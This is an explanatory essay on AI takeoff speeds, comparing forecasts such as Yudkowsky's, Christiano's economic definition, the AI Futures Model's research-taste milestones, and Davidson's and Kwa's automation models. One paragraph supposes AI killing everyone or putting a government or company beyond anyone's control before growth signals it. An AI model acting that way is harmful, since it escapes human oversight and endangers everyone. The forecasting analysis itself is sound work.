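At 60 points per doubling, going from a rating of 800 to 2,882 takes about 35 doublings. At 300 points, it takes seven. If hardware doubles every 18 months, the climb takes about 52 years at the slower rate and about 10 at the faster one. Grace calls the correlations behind the estimate problematic, and naturally larger brains may not show what would happen if someone could add more brain. But her estimate is a reason not to assume that general AI will cross the human range as slowly as chess programs did.

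### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In 2025, a user of the social network X wrote that the chart with the tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, at least partly out of youthful idealism. But he said that his peers had made a clear bet against him on the subject and he had won it, presumably referring to his bet with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about whether AI would soon win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He also said that the range from village idiot to Einstein accounted for less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

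Seven per cent of 75 years is about five years, which is far shorter than the crossing in chess but far longer than Bostrom's few moments. Five years is also hard to reconcile with a start in 2024, because only about a year had passed by 2025. If AI reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, nobody in 2025 could know how long the whole crossing would take. One reader thought it was too early to call the chart a mistake, because AI had gone from barely reasoning to olympiad gold in less than a year and might reach Einstein's level within a couple more years.

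#### What the chart was about

Another reader was confused by the admission, because the chart had seemed to show the space of possible minds, with a vast region above Einstein, and not how long development takes. The text of the 2008 essay supports this reading, and slow progress by language models doesn't show that the region above Einstein is small. But Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the time it takes AI to go from apparently a village idiot to apparently Einstein. In his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had also predicted that at some point AI would improve enormously within weeks or hours. That prediction concerned a later stage, and the progress of current models hasn't tested it.

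#### Whether knowledge can stand in for intelligence

Some defenders of the original argument think that language models make up for mediocre intelligence with enormous amounts of knowledge. A model that has read thousands of solved problems can do well on a new one even if it isn't very good at working things out. If so, the slow progress of recent years shows how long it takes to add knowledge, and an AI that became more intelligent might still cross the human range quickly. A person improves much more from 1,000 games of chess or Go than an AI does, which is some evidence for this view.

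The evidence from games is weaker than it looks. AI developers have had little reason to make programs learn from fewer games, since a program can easily play against itself millions of times. The programs are also far smaller than language models, and larger models tend to need less data. It also isn't clear that intelligence can be separated from knowing how to solve problems. If it can't, a model that has learned thousands of methods is more intelligent than one that hasn't.

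#### Whether human text holds AI back

AI might also slow down near the human level because of how developers train it. A model can quickly learn to imitate ordinary people because they have written so much text, but there is little text by people as capable as Einstein and none by anyone more capable. On this view, progress beyond an ordinary level needs new research at every stage, whereas a different kind of AI might go from nothing to far above Einstein in one training run.

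The record doesn't clearly show such a slowdown. The time horizons METR measures kept growing at least as fast after developers stopped relying mainly on larger amounts of text. Imitation isn't a strict limit either, since in Cunningham's model an imitator can beat the people it learns from in several ways. The two sides may partly be measuring different things. A single training run takes a model from random output to conversation within months, while the improvement from one model to the next looks much more gradual.

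#### When the profile is uneven

The most serious difficulty is that there may be no single date on which AI reached the village idiot's level. In 2026, AI settled open mathematical questions but still couldn't test a video game in real time. For many professions, it isn't clear that AI can do the whole job alone as well as even the worst people in it, although it may already do most of the separate tasks better. If the standard is doing the whole job, AI may not yet have reached the bottom of the human range in those professions. The Rosetta study could date AI's passage through the human groups only because it gave each group a single number.

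How long AI takes to cross the human range can depend on how abilities are combined, even when every date is known. Suppose there are ten abilities, and AI takes three years to go from the weakest person's level to the strongest person's on each. It reaches the weakest person's level on the first ability in year 0, on the second in year 2, and so on until the tenth in year 18. It then passes the weakest person on half of the abilities in year 8 and the strongest person on half of them in year 11, so the crossing takes three years by that measure. But if each ability scores 0 up to the weakest person's level and 100 from the strongest person's level upwards, the average score leaves 0 in year 0 and reaches 100 in year 21, so the crossing takes 21 years.

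### Measuring takeoff by economic growth

According to AI Impacts, a slow takeoff in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* explains that he measures from human-level AI to superintelligent AI. Both milestones are defined by comparison with people, so the length of the takeoff depends on which tasks and people count. Some other models also compare AI with humans, but they use the range among AI researchers.

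Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, avoids the comparison by using world output, the total value of goods and services produced worldwide. He calls a takeoff slow if output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. World output has been growing by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years.

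Christiano thinks a slow takeoff is more likely. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the real thing, so he expects somebody to build a slightly worse version of very powerful AI first. He also expects that version to change the economy nearly as much. Whether this would happen early enough for the takeoff to count as slow depends on how fast AI's output grows.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually and still have no major effect on the economy until it was about to transform it. A reply to that post tests this argument in the case where AI's output simply adds to people's. Suppose people's output stays at 100 and AI's output triples every year. The total first doubles within a year when AI's output goes from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Four years before AI's output reached 100, it was only about 1, so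 the total had already grown from 101 to 200 over those four years. With a little growth in people's output as well, the total would have doubled in that time, so the takeoff counts as slow.

If AI's output grows tenfold every year instead, the total first doubles in a single year when AI's output rises from 12.5 to 125. Over the previous four years, the total grew only from about 100 to 112.5, so the takeoff counts as fast. In this simple model, the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is roughly a tripling of AI's output each year. The model leaves out work that AI can't do without people, which could hold back growth however capable AI becomes.

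#### What output leaves out

Output measures AI's effect on the economy, which can lag well behind its capabilities. The slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* therefore distinguish how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast its impact grows. If laws or customers' habits kept companies from using very capable AI, capabilities could take off years before output did.

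Economic statistics can also miss improvements in capability because of how they weight goods. Suppose a basket of goods costs £100, and AI makes half of it ten times cheaper to produce. The basket now costs £55, so the same money buys about 1.8 times as much. If AI makes that half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over £50 and the same money buys almost twice as much. The further thousandfold improvement raises measured output by only about 10%, because the other half of the basket costs as much as before.

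The definition also doesn't cover some of the outcomes that people worry about most. Yudkowsky mainly expects growth to stay fairly ordinary until AI kills everyone, in which case output never doubles in a year. In less extreme cases, AI could put a government or a company beyond anyone's control before it had much effect on growth, and people waiting for a four-year doubling as a warning would wait too long.

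Calling a takeoff slow can also mislead readers about when it will happen. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that "slow" here means smooth, and a smooth takeoff could arrive sooner. For example, useful early systems might attract so much investment that very powerful AI arrived in 2032, while a sudden breakthrough that nobody had prepared for might not come until 2045. Under Christiano's definition, the first takeoff would count as slow if output had doubled over four years along the way, even though it finished 13 years before the second began.

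## Takeoff models that measure AI by the spread among researchers

An AI that outperforms most people may be no help in building better AI. It could be better than 99.9% of adults at choosing experiments and still be worse than every researcher in an AI company. AI speeds up its own development only if it does the tasks that limit progress better than the people who already do them. Some models of takeoff therefore compare AI mainly with AI researchers rather than with the average person.

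The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, built a very detailed model of this kind, the AI Futures Model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the work of improving AI software into coding and research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Taste matters because computing power for experiments is scarce, and someone who picks the right experiment learns more from the same amount, as *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* explains. If only coding gets faster, a company soon has more experiments than it can run.

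### The milestones and the people behind them

The model has five main milestones, and the human group changes from one to the next.

| Milestone | What the AI has to do | People it is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | All of an AI project's coding | The project's programmers |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of the project's research, with taste equal to the best researcher's | The project's best researcher |
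| Superintelligent AI researcher | Beat the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | The project's best and median researchers |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The best experts in each field |
| Artificial superintelligence | Beat the best people by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | The best people and the median professional in each field |

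The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the automated coder milestone as the point where a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. An AI can reach this milestone without being better than the best programmer at anything, because it may be fast, cheap and numerous enough to be more useful overall. In that update, Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

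An earlier version of the milestone was stricter. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) required a "superhuman coder" that could match the company's best programmer at 30 times the speed, with 30 copies for every human researcher. A forecast for one version can't simply replace a forecast for the other.

The "median professional" in the last row is the hypothetical median person if everyone who took the SAT had trained for the job. Suppose the best surgeon scores 100 on some scale, the median working surgeon scores 90, and the median SAT-taker with surgical training would score 70. Superintelligence at surgery then requires 160 points, but it would require only 120 if the comparison were with working surgeons. Using the hypothetical group keeps the standard from depending on how selective a profession is, but nobody can test that group.

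### Research taste in standard deviations

The model measures differences in taste in standard deviations, a unit for how widely a group is spread. On a bell curve, about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above the average. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and each standard deviation above that multiplies taste by about 1.5. A researcher 3.1 standard deviations above the median, roughly the best of 1,000, has a taste of 3.7, so the experiments they choose are worth 3.7 times as much as the median researcher's.

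The AI's taste is measured on the same scale. Researchers with worse taste than the AI adopt its judgement, the others keep their own, and the company's taste is the average across all researchers. The last column below shows what this implies.

| AI's taste | Share of researchers it beats | Company's average taste |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 (one standard deviation below the median) | 16% | 2% higher |
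| 1 (the median) | 50% | 12% higher |
| 1.5 (one standard deviation above) | 84% | 46% higher |
| 3.7 (the best of 1,000) | 99.9% | 3.4 times as high |

Outperforming most researchers therefore adds fairly little in this model, and most of the gain comes after the AI has passed nearly all of them. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, suspects that even this average gives too little weight to the very best people, because they can set the direction for everyone else. If he is right, an AI better than most researchers but worse than those few adds even less.

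The numbers behind the scale are weakly supported. The model's developers say only some of their inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. They estimated how quickly AI gains taste from how quickly it has crossed the human range on other measures. The records for chess and ImageNet show how much that speed depends on where the range is taken to begin and end.

A survey of 12 people gives a little support to the assumption of equal steps. If the steps are equal, a researcher at the 90th percentile should have a taste of about 1.7, and each standard deviation from there to the top should be worth as much as the average one between the median and the top. The survey's median ratio between those two step sizes was 1.01 assuming 1,000 researchers and 0.95 assuming 100, both close to the expected 1. However, the developers advise taking the survey with "a huge grain of salt".

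### Far above the best researcher

The best human researcher is about three standard deviations above the median, and a superintelligent AI researcher is twice that distance above the best human, or about nine standard deviations above the median. If each step of three standard deviations has the same factor, the factor for all nine is that factor cubed.

| Best researcher's taste (3 standard deviations) | 6 standard deviations | 9 standard deviations |
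|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3.7 | 14 | 51 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 4.35 | 19 | 82 |

Raising the best researcher's taste from 2 to 3.7 less than doubles it, but makes the superintelligent researcher more than six times as good. The last two rows are current estimates. In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that Lifland had moved from 3.7 to 4 because of a forthcoming study by P-Zero Research, and that Halstead, whom the study also influenced, uses 4.35.

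Kwa objects that he has no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median would find research ideas 50 times as good. Nobody else can know either, because on a bell curve only about one person in nine billion billion would be that far above the median, and far fewer people than that have ever lived.

The developers reply that the full model puts limits on taste, so growth eventually slows, and that equal steps are a good approximation around the human range. This describes the model fairly, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a superintelligent researcher is far outside that range and nobody has measured where the limits are.

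The error could also go the other way, because an extra standard deviation could be worth more above the human range than within it. The first AI more intelligent than any person might find many ideas that were too hard for everyone before it. Tom Davidson, who has modelled takeoff differently, takes this argument seriously and suggests checking whether the benefit of extra ability increases as people approach the level of the best person in a field.

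#### Whether progress speeds itself up

The spread among researchers also helps determine whether better taste can keep accelerating progress without extra compute or better coding. Effective compute is the training compute a developer would need to match a given model using present-day methods. Let m be the number of times AI's taste doubles each time effective compute doubles, and let β measure how much harder further software improvements become. If only taste improves, each doubling of AI's boost to research takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before.

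In the model's median case in December 2025, β was 0.315 and m was 0.248. With these values, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last, so improvements in taste alone can't keep progress accelerating. But in 38% of the simulations, m was larger than β and the doublings got shorter.

The value of m depends on the best researcher's taste and on the slope, which is how quickly AI gains standard deviations as it improves. The next table varies both and keeps everything else at the December values. The results are rough because the forecasters also differ on other inputs.

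| Estimate | Best researcher's taste | Slope | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower spread, for illustration | 2 | 2.1 | 2.6 times as long |
| Lifland, before the update | 3.7 | 2.1 | 21% longer |
| Lifland, after the update | 4 | 2.3 | 7% longer |
| Halstead | 4.35 | 2.69 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo | 4 | 3 | 11% shorter |

Three colleagues using the same model and much of the same evidence therefore disagree about whether progress will slow down or speed up.

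Takeoff can still be fairly quick when each doubling takes longer than the last, because companies also keep adding compute. With Lifland's original inputs, the median simulation took about five years to go from an automated coder to superintelligence. Lifland's overall judgement was two years, and Kokotajlo's was one and a half. Both expected a faster takeoff than the model produced, and Lifland's main reason was that the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and the wider economy.

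### Counting ability as extra researchers

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden express AI progress as gains in the number of researchers working in parallel. Davidson starts with how much a slightly more capable researcher contributes today, then asks how many ordinary researchers would contribute the same amount. In his illustration, a one-standard-deviation gain in ability has the same effect as tripling the number of researchers, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast.

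He then assumes that every further standard deviation has the same effect. Three standard deviations are equivalent to having 27 times as many researchers and make progress 3.4 times as fast. Nine are equivalent to having about 20,000 times as many and make progress 38 times as fast.

Taken literally, the conversion is implausible, because perhaps no number of average physicists could do what Einstein did. Davidson accepts this but thinks it is roughly cancelled out by another unrealistic assumption, that adding researchers keeps helping however many there already are. That still leaves the assumption that each standard deviation speeds up progress by the same factor. The AI Futures Model makes a very similar assumption about taste, so neither approach can be used to check the other on this point, where evidence is most lacking.

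The choice of human group also led to an error in Davidson's estimate. He used a survey in which AI researchers estimated that replacing a lab full of median researchers with top ones would make progress 6.25 times as fast. They estimated that replacing the staff of a real lab with top researchers would make it only 2.5 times as fast, presumably because a real lab already has some. Davidson first used 2.5 when he should have used 6.25. After a reader pointed this out, he raised his estimate of how much a tenfold increase in effective compute would speed up progress from 1.5 times to 2.2 times. The inputs he had chosen for his own model implied 4 times. Over three tenfold increases, these figures compound to speedups of about 3, 11 and 64 times.

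Davidson and Houlden's paper also quotes AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what a million-fold improvement in software could bring. A company might go from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts to 30 million that think four times as fast. Each might also be ahead of the top expert by about three times the gap between the top and the median expert. On the AI Futures Model's scale, that would put each AI about 12 standard deviations above the median. If the steps stayed equal that far up, each AI's taste would be about 187.

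One commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* worries that readers will mistake such formal calculations for evidence, when half the inputs to one estimate are guesses from five lab employees. The paper calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and says its specific numbers deserve little confidence, which seems the right way to read it.

### What the last few tasks are worth

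The part of a research project that AI doesn't speed up limits how fast the whole project can go. Suppose a project takes ten weeks and AI does nine weeks' worth of the work instantly. The rest still takes a week, so the project goes ten times as fast, and making the AI better at the parts it already does won't make the project any faster. In general, if AI instantly does a share f of the work, measured by the time it used to take, the speed-up is 1/(1 − f).

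"Better at most tasks" and "better at all tasks" imply very different takeoffs. An AI that instantly does 51% of the work on a project only about doubles its pace. Instantly doing 99% makes the project a hundred times as fast, and at 100% no human work is left to slow it down. The AI's speed matters too. If it does 90% of the work ten times as fast as people, the whole project is only 5.3 times as fast.

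The limit applies only if the rest of the work stays the same, and a company with very fast programmers would probably reorganise. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated in 2025 that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but AI progress only about five times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and discuss the results. By the formula, even a fivefold speedup would require coding to take up about 81% of the time. Kokotajlo and Lifland reached their fivefold estimate partly by assuming that the company would reallocate its chips among projects.

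*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Kwa, METR, February 2026) presents a model built around this formula, with eight parameters compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa wanted it to be easier to understand and less sensitive to time horizons. In the AI Futures Model, one assumption about how the growth of time horizons changes can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

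In Kwa's model, AI's share of the research work approaches 100% but never reaches it. Going from 90% to 99% takes about the same multiple of effective compute as going from 99% to 99.9%, and each step makes human labour ten times as productive. In the AI Futures Model, AI can take over all of the coding at some finite level of capability. Kwa calls his version deliberately conservative.

In his model, research needs compute as well as labour, so even 99% automation wouldn't make it 100 times as fast. Output is proportional to labour raised to a power α, which is between about 0.1 and 0.35 under his assumptions. With the same compute, 100 times as much effective labour gives only 1.6 to 5 times as much research. But compute keeps growing, and in most of his simulations research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times today's level by 2035.

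Kwa's model has a median date in 2032 for 99% automation (he gives both the middle and the end of the year). He concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. This is somewhat reassuring, but the two models aren't independent, because he took his inputs from other forecasting models and from asking around. His model also doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so it doesn't cover what happens after AI surpasses the best researchers. He says takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes research much more efficient.

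### How much AI has sped up research so far

AI's share of the output is a poor guide to the speed-up. Greenblatt thinks that AI was writing more than 70% of Anthropic's code in October 2025, but that most of this code had little value. If AI had replaced 70% of the working time, research would have gone more than three times as fast. In his inputs to the AI Futures Model, Lifland estimated that AI made software research only 1.1 times as fast in December 2025. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks lasting two to four hours. This figure is closer to a share of time, but even if the agents' work were instant and needed no checking, the speed-up on those tasks would be at most about 1.9 times.

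Direct estimates of the speed-up vary widely. The AI Futures Project collected the ones below, and now prefers to predict when an automated coder will arrive by extrapolating the coding speed-up minus 1. Kokotajlo assumes that this quantity doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. He estimates the current speed-up at 2, so the quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. The last column repeats this calculation for the other coding figures.

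| Source | What it covers | Speed-up | Time until an automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study | Coding | 1.04 to 1.2 | 33 to 44 months |
| Greenblatt's private estimate | All labour in AI research | 1.7 | not comparable |
| Kokotajlo's judgement | Coding | 2 | 21 months |
| Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | Coding | 4 | 13 months |

METR thinks its own figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The Anthropic figure is probably too high. People in an earlier METR study systematically overestimated how much AI was helping them, and the AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's staff to tend to overestimate it too.

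Anthropic's surveys also show that the speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the first figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean, so part of the rise could come from the change in method. None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving, which is what a takeoff model needs.

The evidence on research taste is even more divided. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Over 92 pairs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time and the other models did no better than chance. *TASTE* estimates that other experienced researchers would be right 77% of the time. But the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research that put Claude Opus 5, which did no better than chance on *TASTE*,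 on a par with "expert humans".

The most likely explanation is that the two tests measure different things. P-Zero's tasks have answers that researchers can verify, while TASTE relies on opinions, which are noisy. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals and the designers filtered the results.

Even if the P-Zero result holds up, it wouldn't imply a large acceleration. Under the AI Futures Model's original assumptions, an AI with the taste of a company's median researcher improves the company's average taste by only about 12%. That effect is too small to distinguish when estimates of the speed-up range from 1.04 to 4.
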